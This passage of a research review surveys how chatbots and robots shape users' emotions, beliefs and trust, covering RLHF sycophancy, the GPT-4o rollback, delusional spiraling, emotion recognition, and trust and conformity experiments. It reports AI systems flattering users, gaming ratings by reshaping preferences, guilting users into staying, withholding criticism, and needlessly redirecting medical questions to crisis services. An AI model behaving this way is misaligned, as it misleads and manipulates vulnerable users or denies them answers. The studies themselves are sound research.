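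Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but a therapy chatbot that always served a patient's original preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was so restrictive that the system's best action was often to do nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

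Kirk and colleagues call the harmful version of this mutual adaptation "social reward hacking". A system uses social cues to shape someone's preferences in ways that bring short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the person's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the company or the user intending it.

### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a user's satisfaction equals the chatbot's warmth minus the warmth the user expected. After each round, the user's expectation moves halfway to the chatbot's last level of warmth. The chatbot always provides 2 points more warmth than the user expects.

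| Round | Expectation | Warmth | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The chatbot's warmth doubles from 2 to 4 over the first three rounds, but the user's satisfaction stays at 2. A friend whose warmth is always 2 would have pleased this user in round 1 but would give no satisfaction by round 3. If the chatbot's warmth stays at 4 after round 3, satisfaction drops to 1 in round 4 and 0.5 in round 5. A company that looked only at satisfaction ratings would see no sign of a problem during the first three rounds.

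The example also shows why it matters which of the user's changing preferences count. The three rounds are worth 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points if judged by the user's expectation at the start, 6 if each round is judged by the expectation at the time, and only 3 if all are judged by the expectation in round 3.

This all assumes that users' expectations keep rising to match the warmth they receive. They may not always do so, since many dog owners enjoy the same greeting at the door for ten years. If a user's expectation stayed at 0, a constant warmth of 2 would be enough indefinitely.

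### Three dilemmas

Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a person, and connect each with a basic psychological need.

The need for competence creates a conflict between present and long-term wellbeing. A shy man may want a chatbot to write every difficult message for him, but he may become better able to manage alone if it makes him attempt a first draft. Kirk and colleagues suggest that designers could add friction of this kind. Designers would then have to decide how much discomfort a future benefit justifies.

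Autonomy, the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own, is hard to protect in a relationship that keeps changing one's preferences. One test is whether an influence would still work after an honest explanation of it. This helps with Mia's plea not to leave, but it works badly for Bob, who would approve of his own conversion once it had happened.

The third conflict, between AI company and human bonds, concerns relatedness, the need to belong. An AI companion may relieve loneliness, but people used to a partner that never objects may lose patience with people who disagree with them. Loneliness also tends to precede strong attachment to AI, so each could increase the other. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, suggest that habits formed with language models could spread through social networks and affect people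 who never use a chatbot.

Using needs instead of preferences is a sensible way to make the target more stable, because a person's need for other people presumably changes less than their liking for Mia. However, it does not settle what to do when needs conflict.

### How training produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Developers can produce it by accident when they train a chatbot on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, then scores the chatbot's replies during training.

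Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human ratings increases agreement with false beliefs. In their idealised version, training reweights each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections. Training at strength 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), which raises the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 73%. At strength 2, the share reaches 88%. A modest preference among raters can therefore make a chatbot agree much more often. The share would change much less in a chatbot that almost never agreed to begin with.

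Shapira and colleagues tested how common such preferences are, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the best-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. In this test, human feedback therefore favoured correction more often than flattery. The result may be different for advice about a quarrel, where no reply can be checked against a known correct answer.

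Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, since people may reward agreement with their own mistakes. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons work this way.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, for which it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that the added signal and other changes, including better use of memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

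Most of OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve, a problem close to the one Kirk and colleagues had warned about.

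The episode is fairly good evidence that the machine adapted to its users, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The update lasted only a few days, so the episode is not evidence that users adapted. On the users' side, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites work by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic replies increased people's trust in a model and their preference for it.

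### Agreement and false beliefs

A flattering chatbot may do more damage when the user already believes something false. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is named after the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her colleagues are deliberately excluding her. The chatbot agrees confidently and sympathetically. She takes this as an independent opinion, becomes more certain and writes back in stronger terms. The model bases its next reply partly on her messages, so its replies become more suspicious too. As she grows closer to the chatbot, she may also see less of the people who would have disagreed.

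Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this theory with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, another played the chatbot, and a third rated the paranoia in each message. Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the simulated user's next message (coefficient 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's to a similar degree (0.45). But the same model wrote both sides and rated the messages, and some of the simulated chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulations can reveal little about human thinking.

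*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in a real *folie à deux* a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone else, and a chatbot is not psychotic. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the theory requires only that the chatbot's replies follow the user's lead. Dohnány and colleagues also cite a finding that is harder to reconcile with their theory. In a general knowledge task, how much people changed their beliefs was more closely related to how intelligent they thought a chatbot was than to how conscious they thought it was. Emotional closeness may therefore matter less than the theory suggests.

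In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue that even careful thinkers are at risk of delusional spiraling. Their mathematical model has a user who updates her beliefs with perfect logic. She is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. In each round she gives an opinion, and the chatbot chooses one of two news items to tell her about. Each item has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.

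An impartial chatbot chooses at random, so 40% of what she hears is misleading. A fully sycophantic chatbot that never lies chooses whichever item supports her view. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, it will have an item that supports this 64% of the time, because both items point towards safety only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Once she leans towards the false belief, most of what she hears will support it, even though every item is true.

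Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered the user and could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user about sycophancy each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. Warned users were misled more often by a sycophantic chatbot that told the truth than by one that could invent facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

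The paper treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a chatbot's influence. That goes too far, because the modelled user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while a real user may also talk to a doctor or a sceptical relative. The model is more convincing as an account of what can happen to someone who discusses a subject only with a chatbot.

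### Feedback loops in experiments

The best evidence that people absorb a machine's errors comes from experiments that involved no conversation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as "sad".

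New participants judged faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They did so in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's choice for each case, also became biased toward "sad". They had picked "sad" 50% of the time before working with the network and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. When the other answers came from people, and participants knew this, they changed their minds less often and showed no lasting bias.

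The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias, its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it classified every group as sad. This is worrying for affective computing, where people often disagree about what a face or a voice expresses.

In another experiment, people judged the direction of moving dots. An accurate algorithm made them more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People may therefore underestimate how much a system biases their judgment.

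In these experiments, people influenced a machine, which then influenced other people. The machine did not adapt to the individuals it influenced, and nobody was emotionally attached to it. The results therefore support one part of the theory of co-adaptation, but they do not show whether the errors keep growing when the same person and system influence each other for months.

### Changing where people turn for comfort

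Using a chatbot can change people's habits as well as their beliefs. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often come across emotional support while using a general chatbot for something else. For example, someone asking for help with a tense email might mention being upset, get a kind reply and think of the chatbot first the next time they are upset. Shi and colleagues call this "path dependence" because an early choice makes the same choice more likely later. They cite a 28-day study in which people assigned to daily personal conversations with ChatGPT became less inclined to discuss personal issues with a human, while those assigned impersonal topics hardly changed. These were stated preferences, which may not match what people later do.

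De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that people want to give care as well as receive it. A companion that seems hurt when its user says goodbye appeals to the desire to give care, so leaving means both losing a comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. This would explain why a line such as "Don't leave me" can persuade a person who is not feeling lonely to stay.

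### What would refute these theories

Socioaffective alignment is partly a proposal about what developers should aim for, which no experiment could refute. But it also claims that a person's preferences depend on the history of their relationship with the AI. To test this, researchers could randomly assign similar people to different chatbots for several months and measure what they want from chatbots and from friends. If the groups want the same things, or if any differences disappear within days after people stop using the chatbots, treating preferences as fixed would be a reasonable approximation. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI is a first step toward such a test.

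The invented example implies that users will gradually become less satisfied with a constant level of warmth. A trial could test this by keeping one group's chatbot the same throughout. The conjecture about ratings is also easy to test. Developers could train two copies of a model, one on ratings from the people who wrote the messages and one on ratings from strangers. If both copies turned out equally sycophantic, the conjecture would be wrong.

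De Freitas predicts that making people more attached to a companion will make its guilt-inducing farewells more effective. He also predicts that feelings of responsibility for the companion will help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users get from it. If these feelings don't help explain the withdrawal, the caregiving part of his theory adds little.

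The theory of mutual reinforcement needs a stricter test, because a chatbot could strengthen a false belief simply by being persuasive. Researchers could compare people whose chatbot responds to them with people who receive equally agreeable messages about the same belief that were written for someone else. If both groups become equally certain, a feedback loop isn't needed to explain the effect. Such a study would have to use mild beliefs and stop early if anyone became distressed. Reports of delusions cannot replace it because they have no comparison group.

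## Tests of how well systems read emotion and whether warmth costs accuracy

A chatbot or robot can adapt to a person's feelings only as well as it can read them. For a long time, most attempts to read emotion by machine started with the face and assumed that each basic emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. Technology companies sold products based on this assumption. Microsoft promised that one of its services could detect eight states, including contempt and "neutral", from video of a person's face.

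In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether facial expressions reveal six emotions, covering adults in several cultures, children and people blind from birth. They looked for reliability (people who feel an emotion usually make the matching expression) and specificity (people rarely make that expression otherwise). People smiled when happy and scowled when angry more often than chance would predict, but neither reliability nor specificity was strong enough to diagnose an emotion from a face.

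In *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites pooled results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, and its correlation with the measured emotion averaged 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match.

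Other emotion researchers, including Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, replied that faces can carry meaning without a one-to-one match to six emotions. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* supports this view. Tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and reported what their own faces meant, and a neural network found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. Those meanings were 63% the same across the countries, so a robot that learned to read faces in one country would still misread many in another. The study measured what people think an imitated expression means, which may differ from what they feel when they make it unprompted.

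The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A single facial expression gives some information about a person's emotion, but not enough to identify it. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its emotion detector, and the European Union now restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

### What counts as a correct answer

A developer who reports that an emotion detector is "90% accurate" has compared its output with labels that usually come from onlookers. For faces, researchers often photograph people posing an emotion, ask other people to name it and keep the pictures on which most of them agree. *Faking It Isn't Making It* objects that a posed picture has no inner feeling to compare with the label. Agreement shows that the picture looks sad to people, but not whether anyone was sad. The standard pictures also lack tears and blushing, and most come from Western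 countries. Many collections of emotional speech have a similar weakness because they are recordings of actors.

Suppose annotators label thousands of messages, and their majority label matches what the writer felt 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly will score 100% on the test but be right about the writers' feelings only 60% of the time. If most annotators mark "I'm fine, I suppose" as neutral, a model that detects the writer's unhappiness loses a point.

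Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They had 123 Americans supply 729 of their own social media posts and choose the emotions in each from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, as did five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers compared these labels with the writers' own using F1, a score that falls when a reader misses emotions or names wrong ones and equals 1 for a perfect match.

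| Reader | Share of the writer's emotions found | Share of named emotions that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unlike the writer | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| People like the writer | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

The models did better than the human readers, mostly because they found more of the emotions. They still missed half, and most of the emotions they named were ones the writer had not chosen. They also agreed with one another more than the human readers did, so agreement among several models is poor evidence that they are right.

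The test is harsh because its list separates similar emotions, such as sadness and grief, and some writers were labelling posts that were months old. Newer models would probably score higher, but no model can detect a feeling that the writer left out of the text.

### Unequal errors

The "people like the writer" in this study shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and their advantage was small but statistically significant. They matched or outperformed the language models on grief and sadness. Telling the models the writer's demographics improved their performance only slightly, so a company that did this would gain very little while having to collect sensitive information and risking stereotyping its users.

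Emotion-recognition systems can make larger and more damaging errors about some groups than others. In 2018 the information systems researcher Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems that infer emotion from faces. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Such a system could have a good average score and still misclassify one group as hostile.

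Disability can cause a different kind of error. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face, so a robot that relies on facial movement would probably classify many people with the disease as neutral or unhappy, whatever they felt. Companies market social robots to older people, who are more likely to have Parkinson's, so accuracy measured on healthy young adults is a poor guide to how such a robot will perform.

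### A distress detector and its false alarms

Even a good detector's flags will mostly be wrong if it looks for something rare. In an invented example, a companion app checks 100,000 users for acute distress, and 500 of them (0.5%) are in that state. The detector flags 90% of the people in distress (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

- Of the 500 people in distress, it flags 450 and misses 50.
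- Of the other 99,500 people, it wrongly flags 5%, or 4,975.
- It raises 5,425 alarms, of which 450 (about 8%) are real.

A specificity of 99% would cut the false alarms to 995, but more than two-thirds of all alarms would still be false. On a crisis line where 200 of 1,000 callers were in acute distress, the original detector would flag 180 of them and 40 others, so 82% of its alarms would be real. A company therefore cannot assume that an accuracy figure from a clinic applies to the general public.

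The problem is worse for groups whose emotions the system reads less accurately. If specificity were 90% for users who write in a second language and 95% for everyone else, second-language users who were not in distress would get false alarms twice as often.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the chatbot responds. If it asks "Are you all right?", 4,975 people get a slightly odd question. If it contacts the police, thousands of people could be frightened, and some would learn never to mention their feelings again. With these numbers, only a mild automatic response seems justifiable, perhaps with a trained person checking before any stronger action.

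Unnecessary caution can also leave people without an answer. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions. The accuracy of one of Meta's small Llama models fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering their questions.

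### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a chatbot's tone is separate from the content of its answers, as companies often treat it. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing the facts. The instructions, given in the paper's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* (2025), included validating the user's feelings, saying "we" and writing like the person's "closest and most supportive friend".

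The researchers then trained five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama) to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. To check whether the new replies were warmer, they calculated whether each one was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The original and warmth-trained models then answered questions with known answers on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of them, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate in medicine, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which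 seems to describe particular models and harder conditions more than this average.

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example in which most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The training therefore reduced accuracy most when users were sad or mistaken, and a lonely person who asks an AI companion about a frightening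 symptom may well be both.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself explained the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most telling check, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'.

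Shi, Mehreen and colleagues think a comparison with cold replies is not enough. They trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, and left the replies unchanged for one version of each model. This neutral training lowered scores as much as warm training did, and sometimes more. Llama's score on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either kind. A small DeepSeek model's trivia score fell from 49% to 35% with neutral training and to 44% with warm training. They conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between old chat logs and the test questions.

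This is a serious objection for small models. It is weaker for large ones, because cold training on the same chat logs did them little harm. Neither team trained a large model on the unaltered replies, which would be the obvious way to settle this.

Some of Shi, Mehreen and colleagues' own results also count against uniform warmth. In another experiment, they trained on questions closer to the tests and compared an always-warm model with one whose tone suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the always-warm version of all three models scored 9 to 23 points below the original, and also below the version with the varied tone. The test has only 125 items, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

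*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) hints at why warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. Its researchers tried to adjust each independently by altering a model's internal activity. Pushing the model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, and they could not fully remove the link. Human writing may be part of the reason, since people often soften the truth to be kind.

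Together, the experiments show that making a model warm can reduce its accuracy, but not that a warm model must be inaccurate. In these experiments, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the model, the training data and whether the warmth was indiscriminate.

### Criticism withheld from unhappy users

People often ask chatbots whether they behaved badly, and the replies are harder to score than answers to trivia questions, which have right answers. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) addressed this by comparing each model's responses to two versions of the same post. They gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first judged the "narrator" of a post, then received the same post as if the user had written it.

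In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as an unpleasant acquaintance from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. A model judging the narrator described this as highly unethical. When the user was the juror, the model wrote only that jurors should be impartial. When it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, it wrote that some satisfaction was understandable.

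Models withheld between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama) of their critical judgments when the person being judged was the user. However, the researchers asked the models for an opinion of the narrator, but made no request when they presented the post as the user's own. Some of the difference may therefore be ordinary tact towards someone who hadn't asked for an opinion.

The effect of emotion on the models is easier to interpret, because only the note about the user's mood changed. A note that the user was lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 points, compared with 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy.

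With a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreement to agreement and more often stopped taking a position. This evasion is harder for a user to notice than flattery. It is not always wrong, since a good friend may also hold back criticism until a better time, but a chatbot may never return to the subject.

### Newer models and better instructions

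Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. Another model scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for coldness, defined as ignoring, distorting or overriding what the user had shared. For example, a user who has just been humiliated for believing the earth is flat needs both correction and sympathy, and a model can fail to provide one or both.

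With ordinary instructions, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. Seven were cold in 5.5% or fewer. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic and by far the coldest. The researchers then tried instructions that put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
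|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The balanced instructions avoided most of the trade-off, and GPT-6 Astra came close to avoiding it completely. But Pulipaka and colleagues wrote these instructions to suit their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. The failure rates are also probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one model had already failed. About 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would miss nearly all of them.

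### Warmth as a false sign of reliability

A chatbot's kindness gives a patient no assurance of careful advice, whereas a doctor's may give some, since a doctor who cares is more likely to check the dose. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by training them on a few thousand replies rewritten in a warmer style, which taught the models nothing new about medicine and made their medical answers worse. Users would see only the friendlier tone, and developers might not notice the problem either, because most of the warm models still did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

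Finding out whether people trust a warmer system more requires experiments with people. But a company that sells a warm persona should at least test the model with that persona, over several turns, with users who are sad and mistaken. If the company tests only the neutral version, it does not know how accurate its product is for the people most likely to rely on it.

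## Short laboratory experiments on trust and influence

A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Someone with calibrated trust in a robot that gives correct directions 70% of the time will follow it when they have no better information, and ignore it when they can see an exit sign pointing the other way. Overtrust means relying on the robot more than this. Seymour and Van Kleek (2021), in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, use a definition of trust that combines confidence in a system's recommendations with willingness to act on them. The two can differ, as when people tell a researcher that they have little confidence in a machine and then do what it suggests.

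Trust in a system's competence also differs from trust in its goodwill, and a system can deserve either without the other. For example, a satnav may always find the way but take drivers past the petrol stations of a company that pays its maker. Simulated affection mostly encourages people to trust a machine's goodwill, but the best-known experiment on overtrust tested trust in competence, using a robot that only had to show people the way out of a building.

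### Following a robot that has already failed

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire for 26 people. Each person first followed a robot to a conference room. The robot took an efficient route for 13 people and a roundabout one for the other 13, according to the researchers' slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

While the participants were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. According to I-Connect007, an electronics news site, exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette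 had expected those 13 to ignore it.

The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If a quarter of people would refuse to follow such a robot, 13 in a row would follow it only about once in 40 attempts. Following it may not have been a mistake, though. A robot that wanders on the way to a meeting room might still guide people correctly to an exit, and the smoke gave people a reason not to go back the way they came. They had also spent the session following a robot that the researchers had supplied, and may have assumed that it was there to help. None of the 26 participants evacuated without a robot, so the experiment can't show how many would have used the back exit anyway.

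The emergency seems to have mattered. Computerworld (2016) reports that in other experiments, without an emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers' slides describe choices in calm conditions as a coin toss. Robinette compared participants' behaviour in the smoke to people's excessive trust in GPS. People under pressure may have less time to weigh a robot's record, which is a concern for designers of chatbots that people consult in a crisis.

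The slides also cover attempts to repair trust after a robot's error, for example with an apology. Trust was about 23% when the attempt came early and 70% when it came late. The robot's navigation was presumably no better in either case, so good timing alone may be enough to raise trust. Explanations could have a similar effect. Nayyar (2020) cites earlier work in which explanations increased trust in a robot in calm conditions, though in a fire they might also slow people down.

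Later work mostly comes from the same circle of researchers. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) reports that people in the group's studies tend to follow a robot whatever mistakes it has made, and notes that many possible influences on this remain unexplored. Independent replication is hard because a staged emergency has to be convincingly frightening, safe and acceptable to an ethics board (Holbrook, 2023). Virtual reality is one way around this. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study (its plan was fixed in advance) that repeated an earlier real-world evacuation in a virtual version of the building. The robot again tried to lead people to a distant, unfamiliar exit, and their choices were close to those made in the real building.

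None of these results depended on a friendly voice or a claim to care. People can overtrust a machine that doesn't simulate empathy, so removing simulated empathy from a product would not by itself prevent overtrust.

### Children and adults facing three robots

People in a smoky corridor don't know the right answer, but peer pressure can sway even people who do. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors all named the same wrong line. His participants agreed with the actors about 32% of the time. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with three small NAO robots in place of the actors.

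To make the robots seem like individuals, the researchers named them Snap, Crackle and Pop, gave each its own voice and eye colour, and programmed them to fidget, blink and sometimes look at the participant for a second and a half after answering. The robots gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

The 43 children in the study were aged 7 to 9. Of these, 22 sat with the robots and 21 did the test alone. In the 12 rounds where the robots answered wrongly, the children with robots were less accurate than those alone (p = 0.002), and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each round had only two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. In the other six rounds, the children with robots did no worse than the rest, so it is unlikely that the robots had simply distracted them.

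Sixty adults took a similar test, 20 alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with the robots. The human actors made participants much less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect (p = 0.48). In an earlier experiment with four NAOs, another team also found that adults yielded to people but not to robots. These results count against a strong version of the "computers as social actors" theory, which holds that the social response is automatic.

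The title *Children conform, adults resist* suggests a clearer difference between the age groups than the experiment established. Vollmer and colleagues analysed children and adults separately and did not test the difference between them. The two groups also received different instructions. Adults in the robot group read that the study was about how humans and robots judge what they see, which might have led them to expect robot errors. The children heard only that they were taking an "eye test". With 20 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on adults. An experiment comparing two groups typically needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

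No children took the test with human peers, because it is difficult to get a group of children to act convincingly. The study therefore can't show whether robots put more or less pressure on a child than classmates would. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. They reply that this would still be influence, since robots usually belong to someone and can pass on that person's authority. This reply seems right for the ethics of talking toys, where the concern is whether a company can get a child to agree with something, even if the toy's influence comes from an adult's authority.

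Adults may be less resistant to robots' influence than they seem. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that people are seldom alone among robots. They tested the more common situation, in which a robot is in the minority, and report that a social robot can make adults conform. A robot that other people seem to take seriously might be harder to dismiss than three toy-sized robots on their own.

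### The French nudge experiments

Devillers and her colleagues have also studied whether a machine can steer people as well as a person can. RITM, an economics laboratory that took part, calls the project "Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?" and describes conversational devices as neither regulated nor evaluated.

*Nudges with conversational agents and social robots* (Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 at a private primary school. The experiment compared conversations with a Pepper robot, an adapted Google Home smart speaker and a human, each of which made indirect suggestions meant to influence the children's decisions. In the first results, the robot and the speaker influenced the children more than the human did.

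The researchers also recorded the children's voices to detect emotion, interest and understanding automatically. They aimed to build a nudging system that adapts to its user. They had a respectable reason to build one, since nobody can measure the danger of a technique without trying it. But a system that detects a six-year-old's rising interest and times its suggestion accordingly would be just as useful to a toy company.

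The result seemed to go the other way with adults. Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024), in *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, recruited 98 French speakers among the visitors to a cultural association in Paris. Each person first rated on paper, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to adopt seven environmental habits. They then talked to Pepper, a Google Home or one of three women from the research team. Hidden operators controlled the two devices (a "Wizard of Oz" set-up), and the devices and the women followed the same script.

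After some small talk and a few hypothetical choices, the speaker made a remark encouraging or discouraging each habit, then asked for the rating again. One remark described whales with stomachs full of plastic bags, and another warned that making an electric car pollutes as much as making a petrol one. Many of the remarks are arguments or alarming claims, so "nudge" is a loose term for them, and a few come closer to manipulation.

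For three habits (eating less meat, making cleaning products at home and taking the train), no speaker had a significant effect. The table gives the p-values for the other four. A p-value is the probability of seeing a shift at least as large as the one observed if there were no change, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Habit | Human | Robot | Smart speaker |
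|---|---|---|---|
| Buying green beans grown in France | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
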